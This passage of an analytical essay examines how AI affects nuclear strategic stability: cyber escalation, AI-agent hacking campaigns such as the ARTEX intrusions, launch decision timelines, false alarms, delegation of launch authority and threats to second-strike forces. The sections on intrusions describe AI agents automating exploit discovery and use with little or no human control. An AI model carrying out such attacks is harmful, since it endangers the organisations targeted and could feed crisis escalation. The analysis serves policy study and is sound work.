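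For example, a government might break into a rival's power grid to gain leverage in a fishing dispute, without knowing that the grid also supplies a base for nuclear bombers. The rival's officers find the intrusion and conclude that somebody is preparing to disable the bombers. Although no soldier has fired a shot, the rival's estimate of the chance of attack has jumped to a level normally reached only after days of fighting.

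Generous and colleagues apply Hersman's argument to AI-enabled activity short of war. Both works describe what could happen, but neither shows how often it does. New vectors also give a state more choices between a diplomatic protest and an air strike, so they can add intermediate steps to escalation as well as ways to skip them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the new vectors reach systems that the rival needs to survive.

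### Telling a fault from an attack

Armed forces that rely on AI give their enemies something new to attack. An enemy might feed false data to a system that identifies aircraft, or make it unavailable at a critical moment. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study commissioned by the British Foreign Office, used five scenarios to examine how such attacks would affect strategic stability. It found that they may favour the attacker over the defender, and that Britain's defences could lose credibility with both enemies and allies if its AI merely appeared vulnerable. It also warned that where nuclear and conventional forces share communications, an attack on a conventional system could accidentally hit a nuclear one.

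RAND's finding that an ordinary AI malfunction is hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack adds the most to the earlier literature. AI systems sometimes fail without enemy interference, for instance when they meet conditions unlike those in their training data. RAND also finds that the difficulty of identifying an attacker can create further mistrust. Non-state groups may acquire the tools too, which would add more suspects.

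Suppose that in a crisis a system for tracking drones breaks down by itself on one day in 50, and that an enemy sabotages it on one day in 200. When it fails, the chance that sabotage was the cause is 20 per cent. If better engineering reduced ordinary breakdowns to one day in 1,000, that chance would rise to 83 per cent. Greater reliability makes a real attack easier to recognise, but it also makes the rare innocent failure look more suspicious. It is still worth having, because a government has to guess less often.

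Like a hidden AI capability, this uncertainty weakens deterrence, because an enemy may expect its sabotage to be mistaken for a malfunction. RAND's recommendations include fallback options for when AI systems fail, investigations after serious incidents, and channels for communicating with rivals.

The scenarios do not establish how easy such attacks would be. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. Researchers had described many such attacks, but the study found that many were infeasible in practice because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical form of access. This result covers only one type of attack, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022, but it is still a good reason not to count every published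 weakness as a usable vector. Even when an attack is infeasible, a government can become dangerously suspicious if a system fails, because its fear depends on what it thinks the enemy can do.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

Computer intrusions in the autumn of 2026 provide better evidence than scenarios do of how AI changes the number and speed of attacks. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a hacking group that the company links to China. ARTEX is a program that connects language models to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets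 included foreign ministries and American defence companies. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 19 of the targets were American organisations in sectors that included nuclear, defence and finance.

The number of successful break-ins is less certain. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Even the lower figure shows the advantage of making many attempts, since it would mean the group failed against more than 95 per cent of its targets and still got into nine organisations in less than two weeks.

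The agents also worked much faster than people. In the same interview, quoted by The Vanguard USA, a CrowdStrike executive said that an intruder working by hand typically gave up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Microsoft investigated another group it links to China and found that, in several cases, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

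In the CrowdStrike case, a person still chose the targets and gave instructions, and around that time a Google analyst told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human control. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes the group as saying this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the use of a weakness "without a human in the loop". The evidence suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

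None of this required a new method of attack. Google found that intruders were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more targets, and that the tools left traces that made them easier to catch. In terms of the calculation above, AI more clearly increased the number of attempts than each attempt's chance of success. Well-defended networks may also remain difficult to break into. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, but struggled against a network with active defenders. That result dates from the first half of 2026, and later models may do better.

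The spread of one tool among many users may matter as much for deterrence as the tool's speed. State-linked groups and extortion gangs have both used ARTEX, and iTnews reports that CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial institutions to what was probably an individual in China. Identifying the tool therefore does little to identify the attacker. Csernatoni and Pawlak similarly note that accountability is harder to trace when a few people control large numbers of agents, and harder still if an agent carries out an attack that no state ordered.

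The victim may not know the purpose of an intrusion. A spy who breaks into a defence company's network to read its files could later use the same access for sabotage. In peacetime a government will usually assume espionage, because that is what most intrusions have been. If it found 200 intrusions during a military crisis, some of them in its nuclear sector, it might suspect preparations for sabotage instead.

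### Why cyber operations have rarely led to force

States have hacked each other's computers for decades and have almost never responded with military force. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider looked for an explanation in public attitudes by giving Americans accounts of attacks that differed in means and harm. People were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they judged the harm to be comparable. This suggests that the attack vector affects the response independently of the damage. A survey cannot show what a president would do, but a president would face less public pressure to use force after a cyberattack.

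Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan put more weight on the nature of cyber operations in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). A serious cyberattack takes long preparation and access to the right network, so a state can seldom retaliate with one at short notice. The effects are uncertain and usually limited. Secrecy also helps limit escalation, because a government that does not want a fight can keep quiet about an attack.

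Cyber operations have sometimes taken the place of force. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computer systems instead. The best-known exception came a month earlier, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the violence.

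### Many weapons and a short war

The India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025 is a harder test, because both states have nuclear weapons and both used several kinds of attack at once. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two sides sent drones against each other on a scale new to both, and on 10 May they attacked each other's air bases with missiles. That afternoon their directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop fighting.

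The crisis was less severe than we would expect if more attack vectors simply meant more danger. Drones seem to have added intermediate steps to the escalation. Each side could use them to reach targets across the border without risking pilots, and neither treated their arrival as the start of an all-out war. The crisis escalated quickly, from strikes on militant camps to strikes on air bases in four days, but it did not jump straight to the highest level of escalation. Each government also knew the other could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would have kept the strike threshold high whatever the number of drones.

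But one of the bases India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. If a missile had missed, or a Pakistani officer had misjudged its target, a conventional strike could have looked like an attack on nuclear command. Nobody outside the two governments knows how near they came to such a mistake. American officials claimed much of the credit for ending the crisis, but India denied that they had mediated, so it is also unclear how much the two sides' own restraint contributed to the outcome.

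### Whether the record still applies

AI will weaken some of the reasons for restraint in cyberspace more than others. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the limited effect of past operations to uncertainty about what they would do, secrecy rules within governments, and above all a shortage of experts. Of these constraints, he expects AI agents to ease the shortage most. An attacker with more capacity could prepare more operations in advance and have one ready when a crisis began, which would weaken the Lonergans' point about long preparation. Their point about secrecy would still hold, as would the public attitudes that Kreps and Schneider found, at least until a cyberattack killed many people. The FBI responded to ARTEX on 13 November by alerting the organisations at risk, which fits the earlier pattern of restraint. But the incidents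 were mostly espionage and crime, so they did not test how a government would respond to large-scale destruction.

The record also measures how often a single operation leads to force, while AI is increasing the number of operations. Suppose each serious operation has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to force. A hundred operations a year would carry about a 10 per cent chance of at least one escalation, and a thousand would carry a 63 per cent chance, even though no single operation had become more dangerous. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month had ended. That is one company's count over a very short period, and most of the attacks were probably far too minor to carry even a one in 1,000 risk. Governments may also grow used to intrusions and react less to each one.

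The record is probably still a fair guide to routine espionage, and a large increase in such espionage is more likely to exhaust defenders than to start a war. The record is much less useful for judging intrusions into systems that nuclear retaliation depends on. No government is publicly known to have discovered, during a crisis with a nuclear rival, an intruder in the network that carries its launch orders. The reasons for past restraint would be weak in that situation, because the government could not dismiss the harm as limited, and keeping the intrusion secret from the public would not make its leaders any less afraid.

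## How speed affects the decision to strike

A government that found an intruder in its launch network would want time to learn what the intrusion was for. How much time it had would depend partly on the speed of the weapon, the sensors that detect it, the people and software that interpret the sensor data, and the forces that respond. Arguments about AI often treat these speeds as one, although AI affects them very unequally.

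### Four kinds of speed

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, much as it did in 1960, and software can't shorten the flight. Satellites already detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. AI can help most with working out whether a signal is a missile, where it is going and what the options are. It can also speed up planning and passing messages during the response.

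A slow weapon can leave a leader less time to decide than a fast one if it is detected later. Over long distances, a ballistic missile arrives at least as soon as a hypersonic glide vehicle, but the glider flies lower, so ground radars detect it later. Cruise missiles are slower than either, but Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, judged that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. A president could therefore have no time to decide before they hit.

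The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view when it studied how to hit targets that might soon move. It found that a faster weapon was not necessarily the answer, and that there was nothing special about being able to strike anywhere in the world within an hour. If officers need six hours to locate a target, a missile that arrives 20 minutes sooner makes little difference.

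### How many minutes a leader has

Decision time is what remains of a weapon's flight after everything else that has to happen before a response:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − transmission of orders − launch

Blair, a former missile launch officer, laid out a timeline for a case in which Russia fires land-based missiles and the president wants to launch American ones before the warheads arrive. A satellite detects the launch after one minute. By minute 10, warning teams have assessed the data and a general has briefed the president on the options. The president must decide by minute 17, because sending and authenticating the order takes until minute 22 and the missiles need another five minutes to leave their silos. The first Russian warheads land at minute 27.

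A submarine can fire from much closer. Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs* gives a flight time of 15 minutes over 1,500 nautical miles, or about 2,800 kilometres. The figure describes a conventional missile that a manufacturer had proposed, but a nuclear missile on an ordinary path would take about as long. With Blair's figures for the other steps, the calculation is:

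| Minutes | Land-based missile from Russia | Submarine missile from 2,800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment and briefing | 9 | 9 |
| Transmission of orders | 5 | 5 |
| Launch | 5 | 5 |
| Decision time | 7 | −5 |

The seven minutes fit the estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) that a president would have less than ten. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the launch procedures from a 30-minute flight, so warning and briefing would still have to come out of that time. Decision time also depends on how long the launch takes. RAND estimated in a 1975 study (listed among the declassified documents in National Security Archive, 2019) that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.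 Blair allows ten minutes for the order and the launch together. With RAND's figure, decision time would be 10 minutes in one case and −2 in the other.

A decision time of −5 means the president would have to give the order five minutes before the briefing ended. Quicker analysis would help very little. Even if AI cut assessment and briefing from nine minutes to two, the president would have only two minutes to decide.

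A submarine missile could arrive sooner still if it flew on a low path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that its flight could take about as long as land-based missiles need to launch or bombers need to escape. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA doubted that Soviet submarines would attack this way and expected them to use standard trajectories. Los Alamos Study Group's *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond* describes Russia's warning time for an attack by American submarines as extremely short and a timely assessment of the attack as technically difficult.

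The United States could still retaliate. In Blair's timeline, U.S. submarines begin firing after 35 to 40 minutes, when the first Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers fire many hours later. The deadline of a few minutes applies to missiles in silos, the president, and the communications that carry the order.

### Whether AI takes time away or gives it back

In June 2025, SIPRI argued that AI in conventional forces could shorten the time leaders have in a nuclear crisis. When one side finds targets and coordinates its forces faster, the other side has less time between the events it must respond to. SIPRI also expects software to be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys physical laws, but much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends. A president might therefore learn the target sooner without understanding any better why the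 enemy fired.

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, argues the opposite in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He thinks AI could assess a possible attack faster by combining satellite and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on how ready the enemy's forces are. He judges, though he has not measured it, that the added risk of a false alarm is modest because computers already do much of this work.

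Both can be right, depending on whether a faster briefing also brings the decision forward. Suppose AI cuts assessment and briefing in Blair's timeline from nine minutes to four, so that the president hears the options after five minutes instead of ten. If the deadline stays at 17 minutes, the president has 12 minutes to decide instead of seven. The ground radars, which pick up the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, can then confirm or contradict the satellites with time to spare. But if advisers still press for a decision seven minutes after the briefing, the president has no more time to think than before and decides after 12 minutes, perhaps before the radars have reported.

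American planners have historically wanted to use extra minutes of warning to fire their own missiles. In 1959, the United States was developing sensors that could detect Soviet missiles as they took off. According to the National Security Archive, the government science adviser Jerome Wiesner valued the earlier warning because it would give time to fire American missiles before the Soviet ones destroyed them. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

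The US warning system uses some of the available time to check warnings. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, analysts compare a warning with the international situation. They treat it as a viable threat only if two sensors that work on different physical principles agree, such as an infrared satellite and a radar.

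For regional wars, the American armed forces chose instead to send warnings of short-range missiles as fast as possible, and commanders accept more false reports as a result. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines these procedures as they stood in 2011, and some may have changed since. The choice is sensible when a false report only sends soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes, but the same satellites provide both regional and strategic warning. Operators normally have to take two separate actions before they release a regional warning, but a site commander may drop that safeguard in a crisis or war, when a false report would cause the most alarm.

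Institutions, not AI, therefore decide whether to check or to act. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and other human channels time to work. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats AI adoption as a race. An organisation that rewards its staff for speed will probably use the minutes AI saves to act sooner unless somebody sets them aside for checking.

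### What one alarm means

An invented example shows how much a check is worth. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001),

or about 9 per cent. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

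After the first sensor's warning, the leader faces a 9 per cent chance that an attack is under way. A second sensor that is equally accurate, with errors independent of the first's, would let the leader be nearly sure either way. If it also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 99.9 per cent, and if it does not, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Improving the first sensor achieves much less than adding an independent check. If engineers cut its false alarm rate to a tenth of what it was, one alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack, which is a very poor basis for deciding whether to strike. Making the sensor report faster would leave the chance at 9 per cent. Time for an independent check is therefore worth more than a quicker first answer. The check would not be independent if one AI model interpreted both sensors.

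If a crisis has already raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 91 per cent, and a second sensor that detects nothing then lowers it to 9 per cent. With a strike threshold of 0.6, a government that launched on the first report would start a war over an alarm that one more reading could have shown to be probably false. Here p is the chance that an attack is already under way, but the comparison with the threshold is the same as before.

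### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a satellite-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people, so relations were already very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

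Petrov was not certain, and years later he put the odds at about even. But he knew that a sane enemy would be unlikely to open an attack with so few missiles, which gave him a second source of evidence besides the warning system. Suppose he started at 50 per cent, that one real attack in 50 would open with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance of attack would then have fallen to about 4 per cent.

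SIPRI cites Petrov as evidence that human judgement can prevent catastrophe, and says that AI cannot yet exercise doubt. This is only partly convincing, because a programmer could write a rule that five missiles are probably not a first strike, and software would apply it more reliably than a tired officer. Anticipating every reason to distrust a warning is much harder, including the suspicion that the warning system went into service too early. But an officer prone to automation bias would have been no protection, and one with different training might have passed the warning on.

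Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have waited for the radars or dismissed the alarm themselves. But Soviet procedure did give him a few minutes to doubt the alarm. A system that sent the satellites' report straight to the leadership would have saved those minutes and removed his check.

### Launch on warning and delegation

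Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack and before it lands. Blair (2020) explains in *Loose Cannons* that it requires early detection, a quick decision by the president and a rapid launch. Its supporters argue that it helps deterrence because Russian planners have less reason to strike American missiles if they can't be sure of catching them in their silos. Chambers and colleagues accept this argument and advise keeping the option. They add that US policy is not to rely on it, and that the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed.

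In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) reports that critics allege the United States and Russia have launch-on-warning policies in practice. These critics fear that a false alarm could trigger a launch. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack that was not happening. Chambers and colleagues reply that officials correctly identified every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. That record is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the safeguards failed in one serious alarm out of ten, there would be a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten such alarms without a failure.

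A fast conventional war can weaken those safeguards before anyone considers using a nuclear weapon. The fighting may destroy radars and satellites, so a government could lose its second sensor just when an attack seems most likely. It might then have to act on a single report or wait for explosions to confirm the attack. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear policy includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it has a large arsenal and was not expecting an American first strike at the time.

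AI would make such a war faster if it helped armed forces find and attack more targets in a day. The military analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp report in War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations against Iran. This doesn't establish that AI sped up the campaign, because the number of targets armed forces hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft they have and how many targets they chose in advance. To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst would need to compare the time from finding a target to approving a strike with and without the software, and reliable public figures for this are hard to find. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign can't show how a nuclear-armed state would react to an enemy moving at that speed.

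A leader who expects to be killed or cut off may also authorise others to launch. This makes retaliation harder to prevent, which raises the loss an attacker expects, but it also means more people could launch by mistake. If 20 commanders are allowed to fire once they lose contact with the capital, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly concluding in a crisis that the conditions have been met, the chance that at least one does so is about 4 per cent. A rival that knew about this would have more reason to fear an attack the leader never ordered.

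According to Long, the United States has at various times delegated launch authority to lower-level commanders and tried to ensure that a civilian successor could take over. The Soviet Union lacked a clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to delegate. It built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that, once active, would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson expects AI to appeal to states in a similar position, particularly authoritarian ones that doubt their forces could survive an attack. He mentions North Korea and perhaps China, though he finds no evidence that China has delegated launch authority in advance.

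Delegation and launch on warning both respond to the fear that a first strike will prevent retaliation, but launch on warning requires the leader to decide before the first explosion. If authority passes to someone else only after nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership has fallen silent, the leader can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. A system like Perimetr could therefore reduce the pressure to act on a first alarm, provided that it never misjudged whether its conditions had been met. Delegation that takes effect before any explosion lacks this safeguard, because it doesn't require evidence that a nuclear weapon has exploded.

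Geography and readiness also matter. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive much sooner than those in Blair's timeline. But SIPRI points out that China and India have typically stored warheads separately from launchers in peacetime. Weapons stored this way take longer to launch, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. A state that stores them this way accepts a slow response because it expects enough of them to survive an attack. If it lost that confidence, it might no longer accept the delay.

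### Whether the faster side wins

In many kinds of fighting, the faster side has an advantage. A gun crew that locates the enemy's guns first can destroy them, and a missile defence that reacts too late is useless. In a nuclear crisis, however, speed brings victory only if it prevents retaliation. Otherwise, it may mainly frighten the other side into acting earlier.

Suppose a state needs ten minutes to check an alarm, but its rival could destroy its missiles in eight. If one alarm during a crisis means a 91 per cent chance of attack, a government that launches when it puts the chance above 60 per cent would launch before it finished checking. If the rival's attack took 20 minutes, the same government would have time to consult a second sensor, and would wait if that sensor detected nothing. By cutting its attack time from 20 minutes to eight, the rival makes itself more likely to suffer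 a nuclear strike because of a false alarm.

Even faster weapons could leave a state no time to save its missiles by reacting to a launch, as in the submarine example, where decision time is below zero. The state can then accept the loss of its missiles and retaliate with whatever survives, or it can strike first, based on signs such as troop movements and angry speeches. To strike first, it must decide hours or days earlier, on much weaker evidence than a satellite's report of a launch.

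A secure force removes most of this pressure. Chambers and colleagues note that if a few American silos were under attack, the United States would still have hundreds of other land-based missiles as well as its submarines and bombers, so it would have little reason to hurry. Even if every silo were destroyed, submarines at sea would still have hundreds of warheads. A president with that force can wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, or even for the explosions, and still retaliate, so a rival gains little by being fast.

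Responding slowly is also dangerous. Chambers and colleagues describe a second kind of miscalculation, in which a president lacks the confidence to act in time and the enemy carries out further nuclear strikes that the United States might have prevented. An enemy in a regional war might also use a few nuclear weapons because it believes Washington would take too long to respond. But that response would take hours or days and have no fixed deadline, which leaves time for many independent checks. A state can benefit from being able to respond quickly without depending on it. Chambers and colleagues therefore want the United States to keep its prompt option while making its forces and communications more likely to survive.

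A threat to the communications that carry launch orders can put a deadline on the decision to strike, even if every submarine is certain to survive. A president who believed that the network would fail within ten minutes would feel pressure to order a launch while it still worked.

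## Whether AI threatens second-strike capability

Second-strike capability requires surviving weapons and a way to command them. If a state has both, and its rival knows it, neither faster conflict nor additional ways to attack give the rival a reason to strike first.

The model of the strike threshold shows why. In the earlier example, S was 100, and a first strike cost the attacker 10 if it disabled all the victim's means of retaliation and 95 if any survived. If q is the chance of disabling them all,

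F = 10q + 95(1 − q) = 95 − 85q,

and the threshold is 0.95 − 0.85q. When q is close to zero, F stays close to S and the threshold is 0.95. Even an alarm that meant a 91 per cent chance of attack would then be no reason to strike, however little time leaders had to check it. For the threshold to fall to 0.6, q would have to reach about 41 per cent, and for it to fall to 0.2, about 88 per cent. A faster missile or a new route into the rival's computers makes a first strike more attractive only if it raises q, or if leaders believe that it does.

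The balance of power also depends on whether AI threatens second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy argued that while nuclear deterrence lasts, even a state with a large lead in AI will be limited in what it can force nuclear-armed rivals to do. If AI undermined deterrence, that limit would disappear.

### The steps of a disarming strike

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find each nuclear weapon, confirm that it is real, track it until a strike can arrive, and then reach and destroy it. The attacker has to do this to nearly the whole force at once, because the rival can retaliate with any weapons that are missed, and the attacker then has to stop those weapons or survive them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that the attacker must prevent the rival from launching on warning, and that the attacker's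 leaders must overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

Small chances of failure at each step add up across a large force. The table gives invented success rates for an attack on 200 mobile launchers, assuming that the five steps succeed or fail independently:

| Success rate of the five steps | Chance of destroying a given launcher | Launchers left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% at every step | 77% | 45 |
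| 100% at one step, 95% at the others | 81% | 37 |
| 99% at every step | 95% | 10 |
| 99.9% at every step | 99.5% | 1 |

If AI made identification perfect and changed nothing else, 37 launchers would survive instead of 45. To leave only one or two, the attacker would need to be almost perfect at every step. Missile defence lowers that standard somewhat, but if ten missiles survived and the defences stopped nine in ten, one would still get through on average.

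Even a poor country can realistically have 200 launchers. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that North Korea has more than 200 launchers for its short- and medium-range ballistic missiles and has prepared to produce substantially more. The missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker that could not tell which launchers had nuclear warheads would have to hunt every launcher.

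### Silos and the value of hiding

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining hiding, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

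Their evidence is strongest for hardening. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985, but about 20 with the newer missiles. A second warhead for each silo would reduce the 20 to two, if the two warheads failed independently.

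Better navigation and guidance made missiles more accurate, and an attacker doesn't need AI to find a silo, which stays in one place. But as silos become more vulnerable, a state has to rely more on launching the missiles in them before the enemy's warheads land, or on weapons that the enemy cannot find. AI matters most to the search for these hidden weapons.

### Mobile missile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force afterwards found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher, as opposed to decoys and ordinary trucks. Lieber and Press point out that the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process and transmit their data much faster.

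AI is well suited to part of this work because it can search far more images than human analysts can, pick out vehicles shaped like launchers, and combine a satellite image with a radio signal from the same place. Drones that stay over an area could help follow a launcher once software had found it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that such tracking could put pressure on second-strike forces but stresses the delay between locating a launcher and hitting it. The attacker has to send the location to its forces and launch a weapon, and the launcher has moved by the time the weapon arrives.

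The area an attacker must cover grows with the square of the time between sighting a mobile launcher and striking it. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs ten minutes to process a sighting and give orders, and its missile flies for 20 minutes. In that half hour the launcher could move to anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need about 44 warheads to cover that area. If AI cut the processing time from ten minutes to one, the attacker would still need about 22.

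The figures don't account for launchers mostly keeping to roads, which would reduce the search area. The attacker could also avoid the problem by watching the launcher continuously and correcting the missile's course in flight. Horowitz thinks that relying on tracking and striking launchers simultaneously across a large country puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies. The crew can also hide the launcher in a tunnel or under a bridge, where sensors can't take images for software to analyse.

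### Submarines

Submarines have a better reputation for survival, but according to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol during some periods of the Cold War. The Soviet Union learned, partly from spies, how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and it built quieter ones. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the effort to locate them as evolving together, and the same is true of submarines and the effort to track them. Trailing the submarines would not have been enough to disarm the Soviet Union, because it also had a large force of land-based missiles.

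AI can help recognise a submarine's sound against background noise and decide where to search next. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort that sought to build oceanographic datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. However, a sensor's range also depends on how noisy the target and the sea are. If an underwater drone can hear a quiet submarine five kilometres away, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching ten million square kilometres, roughly a quarter of the North Atlantic, would take about 127,000 drones. If AI doubled the range, it would still take about 32,000.

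An attacker could instead watch the narrow passages that some submarines must use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This works better against British and Chinese submarines than against those that can sail straight into the open ocean. Horowitz judges that even these passages would need so many sensors that monitoring them would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

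Detecting a submarine in a passage also doesn't reveal where it will be a week later, so something has to follow it. The power needed to push a drone through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A drone whose battery lasts 30 days at three knots would therefore last less than four days at six, ignoring the power its electronics use. A nuclear submarine can go faster than six knots for months.

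The drone must also report what it finds. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and sound takes more than a minute to travel 100 kilometres, carries little data and may give the drone away. If the drone surfaces to use a radio, it may lose the submarine. Better software can reduce how much data the drone has to send, but it can't change how poorly radio travels through seawater.

Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. He notes that radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and that some laser sensors could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Large constellations of satellites with these sensors could search the oceans repeatedly. But a captain might avoid detection by slowing down, diving deeper or staying under cloud, and Pimpale says that only underwater drones could track submarines consistently. His scenario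 therefore still depends on overcoming the drones' limited battery power and communication.

### A large gap in AI capability

In a June 2026 article for the Foundation for American Innovation, the technology-policy think tank where he is a fellow, Pimpale argues that the requirements for a disarming strike have protected deterrence because meeting them all at the necessary scale was too expensive, not because physics ruled it out. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of military hardware by 90 percent. A state with a large lead in AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors faster than a rival could respond. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the article, estimates that this buildup would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

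He illustrates the change with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a state can exhaust the defender's budget by building more missiles. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

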